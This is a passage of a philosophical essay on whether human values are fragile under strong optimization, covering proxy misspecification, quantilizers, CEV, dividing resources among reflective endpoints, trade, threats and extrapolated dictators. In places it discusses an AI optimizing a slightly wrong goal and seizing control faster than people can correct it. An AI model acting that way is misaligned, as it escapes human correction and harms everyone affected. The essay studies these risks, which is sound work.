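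A proxy can be wrong about more states without being catastrophic if humans consider many states perfect. As long as human values give at least three different scores, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If 99 of 1,000 states are perfect, it has to be wrong about at least 100, or 10%. This gives some support to the tolerant view of endpoints, since people who would be fully satisfied with many different worlds are harder to disappoint completely.

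But the definition of catastrophe is strict, because it requires every optimizer to end badly. An agent might agree with humans about all the perfect states but also rate one terrible state just as highly. Its values wouldn't count as catastrophic, because some optimizers would end up in a perfect state, even though others would end up in the terrible one.

Another version has infinitely many states, like the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box, and both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The researchers sample states at random and make sure that $f$ and $g$ rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. Some catastrophic proxy will satisfy this condition, however small the tolerance is and however rarely they allow larger differences. One such proxy is roughly $f$ with a very thin spike added at a state humans consider the worst. Random samples would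 hardly ever land on the spike, but a powerful enough optimizer would find it.

Reflection seems unlikely to give anyone a spike like this. In a more realistic model of the endpoints of reflection, the agent cares about everything humans care about and always prefers more of each, but makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant owner might care about both the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are. An agent that also cares about both could still decide to serve as many meals as possible to very dissatisfied customers.

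How bad the outcome can get depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where getting more of one thing means getting less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible amounts are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if humans score some point on the frontier at η or lower. They also show that a fully catastrophic proxy requires an unusual set of possibilities.

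The shape of the frontier can matter as much as the difference in values. Suppose humans value $2a+b$ and the agent values $a+2b$. If the agent has 100 units to divide between $a$ and $b$, it will put them all into $b$, which gives humans 100 out of a possible 200. But if the frontier is the quarter circle $a^2+b^2=100^2$, each extra unit of $b$ requires giving up more $a$ than the last. The agent will then choose about $a=45$ and $b=89$, which gives humans 179 out of a possible 224, or 80%.

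These theorems address whether bad proxies exist, not how likely training or reflection is to produce one. Cross and colleagues say their spiked proxy isn't particularly natural. To estimate the probability of getting a bad proxy, they would need to know how likely each proxy is. They considered assuming that simpler proxies are more likely, but a proxy's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and choosing the right language can make any given proxy as likely or unlikely as one wants.

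The theorems also describe what happens as power goes to infinity, so an agent that optimizes less might do much better. Cross and colleagues mention the quantilizer, which picks from a top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. In the example with 1,000 states, picking at random from the agent's top 10% gives a 1% chance of the bad state and an expected human value of about 0.85.

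### Which small differences?

The researcher Katja Grace has questioned whether Yudkowsky's examples are typical. They involve a mind that completely lacks some value, which is only one way for values to differ slightly. She notes that a face without a nose doesn't look human, but machine learning systems tend not to leave out the nose when they learn to generate faces. An AI that learned human values from many examples might make similarly mild mistakes.

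However, generating a typical face is easier than generating the most face-like image possible. Researchers who search for the image that a network responds to most strongly can end up with meaningless noise. Yudkowsky himself now puts less weight on the idea of a single missing value. In a remark quoted in Carlsmith's 2025 essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, he says that current technology is too poor to get every value but one right. He expects an AI to get parts of human values roughly right in training, and then to maximize them in ways very different from what its builders hoped for.

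Armstrong thinks descriptions of values are fragile but the values themselves are fairly robust. In *On the fragility of values*, he imagines that the correct scoring function $U$ is the lowest of a hundred components, including friendship, love and autonomy. If the programmers forget autonomy, they get $V$, the lowest of the other 99. An AI that maximizes $V$ has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so $U$ will probably be zero. Although the programmers left out only one component, Armstrong doesn't consider $V$ close to $U$, because a world that is ideal according to $V$ is terrible according to $U$.

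The function $U+W$ would actually be close to $U$ if the error $W$ always lay between 0 and 1. An AI that maximizes $U+W$ would then do at most one unit worse, as measured by $U$, than an AI that maximizes $U$. The error can raise a world's score by at most one unit, so a world more than one unit worse than the best would still score lower than the best.

Armstrong reaches a different conclusion from Cross and colleagues because they measure small errors differently. A thin spike is a small error if we count how many states it affects, but a large one if we look at its height. So Armstrong's argument reassures us only if the error is small in every state, including those nobody has thought of, and if one unit is a small part of what is at stake.

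A reader objected that an AI might create autonomy without trying to, just as modern industry produces carbon dioxide. Armstrong replied that such cases are unusual, since industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules.

AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks people often talk past each other because they treat "is value fragile?" as a single question. He thinks fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so to measure it we have to specify how we are changing the motivations of those who shape the future, and how those motivations lead to an outcome. One person may be imagining a maximizer that suddenly takes control with a slightly wrong goal, while another imagines many partly aligned AIs in a society that keeps correcting them. They could give opposite answers without disagreeing about either case. Grace makes the related point that if AIs gain influence gradually, much depends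 on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows.

Even if only a few sets of values lead to good outcomes, people might still find one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet powered flight is common because designers aimed for it. However, designers can test whether an aircraft flies. People reflecting on their values have no comparable test if nothing favors one endpoint of reflection over the others.

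### Other people and later selves

Path dependence and value fragility are separate claims. A person's endpoints might differ without leading to very different worlds, as in the quarter-circle example. And even if tiny differences would be disastrous, every reasonable way of reflecting might lead her to exactly the same values. Fragility threatens the acceptable range only if her endpoints differ and strong optimization makes those differences much worse.

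Yudkowsky claimed in 2009 that a good future has to inherit human morals and metamorals. Presumably every endpoint of a reasonable extrapolation procedure does inherit them. But as Carlsmith points out, this is only a necessary condition, and some human values might still lead somewhere terrible. So Yudkowsky's claim doesn't settle whether small differences between the endpoints would ruin the outcome.

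Carlsmith also points out that extremal Goodhart isn't restricted to AIs. If it applies to any two agents with slightly different values, it applies to any two people. Some of his friends would even be happy with futures that Yudkowsky says would be empty of value, such as endless repetition of the best experience, or experience machines, which give people wonderful experiences that aren't real. Even people who share a theory, such as classical utilitarians, could turn out to have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might think a universe full of another's favourite kind was a waste.

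By this reasoning, a person's later self is also a threat, because reading a book, falling in love or even having a minor illness might permanently change her values slightly. If slight differences are ruinous, even the order in which she reads two novels could lead to the loss of nearly everything she cares about. She could then trust only her present self with the future.

Carlsmith describes this view but doesn't accept it. He thinks "tons of humans" would do much better than paperclips, and that many assumptions behind the view are questionable. He also thinks much of the problem comes from imagining that someone becomes dictator of the universe and optimizes it as hard as possible. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they have lived together partly by keeping anyone from getting that much power.

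A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that if adding people with different values to the world were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, which seems wrong. This is a good reason to think that we can live among people who don't share our values, but it isn't much evidence that any of them would make a good dictator.

Our confidence that our friends are better than paperclip maximizers comes from watching them make ordinary choices, on which different value systems tend to agree. We haven't seen what they would do after a million years of reflection and with the power to rearrange galaxies, so our confidence in them doesn't show that value isn't very fragile. It would help if people's values converged on reflection, but Carlsmith thinks this is a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

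### Does an AI need exactly the right values?

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith grants that value is fragile if an AI optimizes the long-term future extremely hard and its values give no real weight to exactly the right thing. He accepts that the result will then be roughly worthless. But he doesn't think people should try to build an AI like that. They could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and he thinks they could make more mistakes with its motivations and still be safe.

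One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which is the same as honesty except in some unusual cases. If each AI uses its concept only to rule out actions, and chooses among the rest on other grounds, the difference matters only when they face an action on which the two concepts disagree. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing photographs of cats, which seems to require a less accurate concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible. Even if an AI did look for the most schmonest action, there is no particular reason to expect that action to be taking over the world.

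He doesn't think this makes such AIs safe. An AI that also has long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its filters don't exclude. If AIs do have alien motivations, he thinks people should try very hard to avoid having to rely on them.

Carlsmith grants that value is fragile if an AI steers the whole future towards one endpoint. Yudkowsky's more cautious version of CEV is closer to a filter, at least when it only prevents outcomes that nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes oppose. To keep people out of the brick world, the AI needs to know that the brick world ranks very low by their endpoints, and it can know this even if its picture of each endpoint is fairly inaccurate.

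### A loss by whose standard?

Cross and colleagues assume that $f$ is what humans really value and that $g$ is an imperfect copy. But if nothing privileges either of two endpoints of the same person, each is an imperfect copy of the other. The best world by endpoint 2's standards might be a ruin by endpoint 1's, and vice versa.

Under the agreement rule, it would then be unsettled whether she loses anything by reaching endpoint 2. This isn't very comforting. In the earlier table, world A ranked highest by endpoint 1 and still scored 40 out of 100 by endpoint 2. If value is fragile enough, it might score close to 0. Whichever endpoint she reached, she would have lost nearly everything by the standards of another with an equally good claim, unless she could find a compromise that did well on both. Endpoints might even differ in how fragile they make value, since one could average the components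 of a good world while another multiplied them.

She could judge by her present values instead. If she cares about novelty now, she can regard an endpoint that leads to endless repetition as a loss, even if she would be content there. But she wanted to idealize her values because she thought they might be wrong. Someone who is already unsure what is so bad about experience machines can't easily tell whether an endpoint that favours them has lost something important or corrected a prejudice.

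People who believe in independent value do have a standard, at least in principle. For them, fragility makes path dependence more worrying, because someone whose endpoint was only slightly wrong might create a world with almost no value.

Some outcomes are losses whichever standard is chosen. If a world without consciousness is worthless by all of a person's admissible endpoints, then it is determinately worthless for her. An AI could still produce such a world by aiming at one of those endpoints and getting it slightly wrong. So even someone who would be happy with any of several endpoints has reason to insist that the AI represent the chosen one accurately.

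## How much is lost by landing on one endpoint rather than another

Suppose a person has $N$ equally likely endpoints, and whichever one she reaches, an AI creates the world that ranks highest by its standards. Take any one of these endpoints and score everything by its standards. Its own ideal world is worth 1, an empty universe is worth 0, and the ideal world of each other endpoint is worth $c$, the cross-value. She has a $1/N$ chance of getting the world worth 1, and otherwise she gets a world worth $c$. The expected value is therefore

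$$\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}.$$

With ten endpoints, this is 0.91 if $c$ is 0.9 and about 0.11 if $c$ is 0.01. Leaving the endpoint to chance therefore loses an average of 9% of the best outcome's value in the first case, which seems tolerable, and 89% in the second.

As the number of endpoints grows, the expected value approaches the cross-value $c$. If $c$ is 0.01, the expected value falls from about 0.51 with two endpoints to 0.011 with a thousand. If $c$ is 0.9, it falls only from 0.95 to 0.9. So a better procedure that eliminates some endpoints helps a lot when cross-values are low, but hardly at all when they are high.

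The average can also hide a big risk. With two endpoints and a $c$ of 0.01, the expected value is about half the value of the best outcome, but she has an even chance of getting a world almost worthless by the standards in question. Someone who wants every possible result to be good enough should look at $c$ rather than the average.

The model uses one number for every pair of endpoints, an assumption that can fail, as the earlier table of worlds shows. Endpoints 1 and 3 both rank A first, so picking an endpoint at random leads to A two times out of three and to B otherwise. The average score is 80 out of 100 by endpoint 1 but only 60 by endpoint 2, because A scores just 40 by endpoint 2.

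A more important feature of these examples is that $c$ is never negative, which means that no endpoint's ideal is worse than nothing by the standards of another. Suppose that by the standards of one of ten endpoints, its own ideal is worth 1, eight of the others are worth 0.9 each, and the last is worth −10. The expected value is then (1 + 7.2 − 10)/10 = −0.18, so an empty universe would be better than the lottery. If the last ideal were worth −1, the expected value would still be 0.72, so one bad endpoint in ten makes the lottery worse than nothing only if it is bad enough.

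### Dividing the universe instead of picking

The AI could also give each endpoint an equal share of the universe's resources. For simplicity, suppose $c$ is 0, so each share is worthless by the other endpoints' standards. How much is lost then depends on how quickly value grows with resources.

| | Two endpoints | Ten endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick, on average | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Equal shares, value proportional to resources | 0.5 | 0.1 |
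| Equal shares, value grows with the square root | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Equal shares, 1% of resources is enough | 1 | 1 |

If value is proportional to resources, dividing them among the endpoints is no better on average than picking one endpoint at random, though it removes the risk of getting nothing. Total utilitarianism roughly fits this description, since twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. Forethought estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

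A square root might suit someone who values variety and thinks the thousandth new art form adds less than the tenth. The last row fits people who mainly want their families and communities to live well, or who want to keep Earth's ecosystems intact. They could have nearly everything they want even if the other galaxies went to somebody else.

Many people would say that there is a limit to how good things can get. Forethought points out that the effect of this view depends on what the limit applies to. The view belongs in the last row only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes. If it applies instead to the value of the whole universe, which may already contain a vast number of alien civilizations, humanity can add only a little to a huge total, and over such a small range even a curve that flattens out is almost straight. For example, if value is the square root of the total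 and the universe already contains a million units of good, adding one unit raises value by 0.0005, and adding half a unit raises it by almost exactly half as much. A limit on the difference humanity makes is a stranger view, because it ignores how well everyone else is doing.

The loss also depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to bad things. Someone might subtract the bad from the good and apply the limit to what remains, which would still leave her close to the maximum. Or she might apply a limit to each separately. If 1% is enough to reach either limit and the limits are equally large, the good and the bad cancel out. In Forethought's model of the second method, using one part in $10^{22}$ of resources for bad things is enough to eliminate half the value of the best future. People who apply separate limits would gain little from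 dividing the universe if anyone else's share contained things they considered bad.

### Would reflection bring the endpoints together?

Division wouldn't be necessary if everyone's values ended up in the same place. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that they would. They mostly discuss convergence between people, but several of their reasons also apply to the different endpoints one person's values could reach.

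MacAskill and Moorhouse think the wide agreement among people today is weak evidence about where reflection leads, partly because people have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever directions they choose, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse model this as a random walk on a plane, in which the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so if they walk for a hundred times as long, they will be ten times as far apart on average. The same would be true of two runs of one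 person's reflection.

This model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back, though good arguments might. A steady pull towards one place would keep the distance between them from growing forever, just as the slight pull in Friedman's urn eventually brings the proportions together. So the random walk illustrates how endpoints could drift apart, but it isn't evidence that they would.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument concerns what could pull people toward the same endpoint. Moral truths that are independent of us might do so, but they could be so alien that people wouldn't want to learn or act on them. If there are no such truths, ethics has many "free parameters", details that the facts and consistency leave open. Even two classical utilitarians who agreed about which pleasures are best would have to agree about which brains or machines produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and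 Moorhouse compare expecting them to agree to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

This would matter less if most kinds of happiness were nearly as good as the best kind, but Forethought doubts that they are. In a survey it cites, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds very different from ours might be capable of much more intense experiences. If a few uses of resources are far better than the rest, cross-values could be very low even between people who share a theory. But the survey is weak evidence about value, since people could find one experience twice as intense as another without thinking it was twice as valuable.

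Some commenters replied that they expect that, after reflection, they would care about other people getting what they want, especially people who are similar to them now. If so, $c$ would be higher, since another person's ideal world would be good partly because that person wanted it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this as a reason to expect agreement, but they compare the commenters' expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that he and his classmate will be best friends forever.

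The commenters' reply seems stronger when the endpoints all belong to one person, because they start from the same memories and attachments, some of which may survive any reasonable procedure. If the person loves her children at every endpoint, each of her ideal worlds is likely to be good for them. That would set a lower bound on $c$, though possibly a low one, since looking after her children takes very little of a universe's resources.

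### Trade

People whose values stay far apart may still be able to trade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, most people want a comfortable, fairly ordinary utopia, and a small group are total utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took all the other galaxies, both groups would get almost everything they could have hoped for. Groups could also trade over time or risk, for example if one wanted goods soon and the other was happy to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make such deals easier, because it could find them easily and make contracts impossible to break.

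People who want the same resources for different purposes can sometimes use them for both at once. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mostly about wisdom might agree to create people who are very blissful and very wise. If each considers this 90% as good as their own ideal, they both do much better than if each got half the universe.

Similar values can make compromise harder. If Annie and Bob both think worship is what matters but believe in different gods, neither will see much value in a compromise. Annie would find it easier to reach a deal with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. The endpoints one person could reach might resemble Annie's and Bob's values, since they could easily concern the same part of life but differ about what to do with it.

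The hardest case for trade is when everyone wants as many resources as possible and has a different idea of the best use for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that this will become common as people get richer. Suppose someone values spending $x$ on her own comfort at $2\sqrt{x}$ and spending $y$ on a cause at $y$. She does best to spend the first unit on comfort and every unit after that on the cause, so with a million units she would spend all but one on the cause. The cause needn't be altruistic, because she might just want to collect galaxies. And MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that today's billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year.

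Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives a more hopeful view of this case. Suppose each person can spend her resources on something only she values, or join everyone else in producing "consensium", which they all value a thousandth as much. If everyone joins, each person gets a million times as much consensium as she could have produced of her own good, so she is a thousand times better off by her own standards.

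If a million people have equal shares, the deal raises what each person gets from a millionth of her ideal to a thousandth. That is a thousand times what she would get alone, but still 99.9% less than if she controlled everything. Each person would also do better by keeping her own share while the others put theirs toward consensium, so they need a way to enforce the deal.

Shared goods help less when there are only a few endpoints. With two, an equal split already provides half of each ideal plus whatever the other half is worth, so a shared good has to be worth more than $(1+c)/2$ to beat the split. In the earlier table, P scores 60 by endpoints 1 and 2, while splitting the universe equally between A and B scores 70 by both if value is proportional to resources.

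Treating one person's endpoints as trading partners is also problematic because she reaches only one of them. Once she does, she may see no reason to give resources to values she might have had, so she should arrange any division before she knows where her reflection will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about groups. Nobody yet knows what they would value after reflection, so they may agree to terms they would later reject.

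### Threats and concentrated power

Bargaining makes threats possible. In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, she spends them on things he doesn't value, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, he would probably have been better off if she had never existed.

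Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the rest for good things. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of the best possible. If they count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and an empty universe would be slightly better. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats could lose most of what they have to those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure any legal system could reliably prevent this.

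An AI can avoid the problem by dividing resources between one person's endpoints according to a fixed rule, because the rule leaves no opportunity for threats. The problem could return if simulated delegates bargained for each endpoint, as in the earlier example where 1% of delegates could take the whole future by threatening to create a hell.

If very few people have power, there may be nobody with the right values to trade with. Suppose one person in a hundred would end up with values that are good by some standard, and rulers are a random sample of humanity. The chance that at least one ruler has those values is 1% with a single ruler, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand. Sharing power widely isn't enough, though, because a majority could still forbid whatever a minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most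 rich countries.

They consider partial agreement combined with trade the most likely way to reach a future at least half as good as the best feasible one. In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth 5–10% of the best one. His estimate leaves aside the risk of vast suffering, which he calls a big caveat.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that Forethought's toy model cannot produce a future worse than nothing, because it multiplies factors between 0 and 1, yet people could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat digital minds. The reply also notes that trade is important only if some people have the right values, others don't, and the first group has significant power, which may be an unlikely combination. This second objection is weaker for someone who has several endpoints and no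 reason to call one of them right, because she can value a compromise without knowing which party is correct.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says he and MacAskill set negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely. Another participant asks why anyone should aim for a near-perfect future if we will probably miss it. He would rather improve society's ability to move towards better conditions and settle for a very good result that is easier to reach. This is close to the tolerant view of endpoints, and it is most attractive if such a result exists.

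### Would one ruler's extrapolated values be tolerable?

A dispute on LessWrong in 2026 shows how far apart people's estimates of $c$ can be. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, asked what would happen if an AI extrapolated Putin's values alone and acted on them. He imagined Putin secure in his power, able to learn any fact, and free to make himself wiser. Habryka thinks that Putin has done terrible things, but that the result would probably be pretty good, and much better than an empty universe or one shaped by the values of an animal or a present-day chatbot.

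He argues that dictators do much of what they do to stay in power, and would have no reason to do it once their power was secure. They also have friends, people they love, and a sense of beauty that most humans share. A dictator who hated Bob might torture him forever, which would be awful, but would be unlikely to fill galaxies with copies of Bob to torture. The dictator also wouldn't create suffering by accident, because the most efficient way to produce meat is to grow muscle and fat without a mind.

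Thane Ruthenis replied that this future had a lower expected value than extinction. Some people enjoy having power over others *because* the others suffer, so a painless substitute wouldn't satisfy them. A religious zealot who had come to see hell as part of a just world might still want it after losing his faith. A selfish ruler might not bother to fill the cosmos with flourishing people. If he kept only a small court around him, nothing on a larger scale would make up for the cruelty there.

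Part of the disagreement is about psychology. Habryka put the chance that Putin would want others to suffer for its own sake at about 3%, and thought people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. Others described people who seem to enjoy cruelty for its own sake. There is little evidence about what such people would want after long reflection, because nobody has gone through that kind of reflection.

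Even if we knew the ruler's psychology perfectly, the outcome might depend on the extrapolation procedure. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) imagines Hitler gaining both perfect knowledge and the power to rewrite his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he may learn that Jews didn't cause the things he blamed on them, and give up his hatred. If the power comes first, he may worry about losing his convictions and make them permanent before he learns anything. The first endpoint is tolerable and the second is monstrous, so a single person's endpoints could have a negative $c$ between them.

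One commenter answered that proper extrapolation would include both branches and act only where they agreed, which is Yudkowsky's cautious version of CEV. Another thought that a Hitler who locked in his beliefs wouldn't have finished extrapolating his values. That seems right if his hatred depended entirely on false beliefs. But he might have come to enjoy feeling superior, and it is less clear that learning any fact would change that.

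The same post guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would go on hurting others for no strategic reason, even with godlike power and knowledge. One commenter put the share with more sadism than empathy at about 1%, rising to perhaps 10% among people likely to gain such power. Another thought that fewer than 5% would want suffering on a large scale. All these figures are guesses. If everyone else would create equally good worlds, a randomly chosen ruler is better than an empty universe only if the good worlds outweigh the bad ones when each is weighted by its probability.

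| Share of people who would create a bad world | How many times worse than nothing it can be, compared with how much better the good worlds are |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |

Two people could agree that 5% of rulers are sadists and still disagree about the gamble, because one thinks the worst suffering counts ten times as much as the best happiness and the other thinks it counts a hundred times as much. One of Habryka's critics would prefer no future at all to a new paradise in which one person suffers the longest torture physically possible, so no plausible estimate of how many rulers are sadists would reassure him.

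Habryka thinks nearly all humans would create something worthwhile, while MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect shared human preferences to be enough for people to converge on the same values. These views are compatible because Habryka is comparing the result with an empty universe, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are comparing it with the best one. If an empty universe is worth 0 and the best one is worth 1, another person's ideal could be worth 0.01, which is far better than nothing but still loses 99% of what was possible. Habryka also says he would prefer a future based on his own values.

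### When fragility defeats tolerance

Whether a low cross-value $c$ is tolerable therefore depends on what counts as good enough. Suppose a person wants at least half of the best outcome by the standards of each endpoint. If she will accept this on average, a random pick among ten endpoints is good enough as long as $c$ is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. If she wants it guaranteed, $c$ has to be at least 0.5. Strong optimization may push $c$ well below 0.5 by making similar values favor very different outcomes.

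Even when cross-values are low, tolerance can survive if she can divide the universe among the endpoints. If value grows with the square root of resources, equal shares guarantee each endpoint half of its ideal for up to four endpoints, even when $c$ is 0. If value levels off quickly as resources grow, equal shares can do this for many more. But if value is proportional to resources, no division can give every endpoint half of its ideal when there are more than two endpoints and $c$ is near 0. She would then need a world that is good enough by the standards of all of them, and there may not be one. If there isn't, fragility holds, because any outcome will lose more than half of the ideal value by the standards of at least one endpoint with an equally good claim.

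She could lower the standard and ask only for a great improvement on today's world. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren, since it could be vastly better than the present and all the joy and freedom in it would be real. A $c$ of 0.01 or much less might then be enough for her.

Lowering the standard doesn't help if one endpoint's ideal is worse than nothing according to the values of the others. Dividing resources might not help either, since even a small share could contain an enormous amount of suffering. In that case she has to exclude the endpoint, or stop the AI from creating the worst of what that endpoint favours, before she leaves anything to chance.
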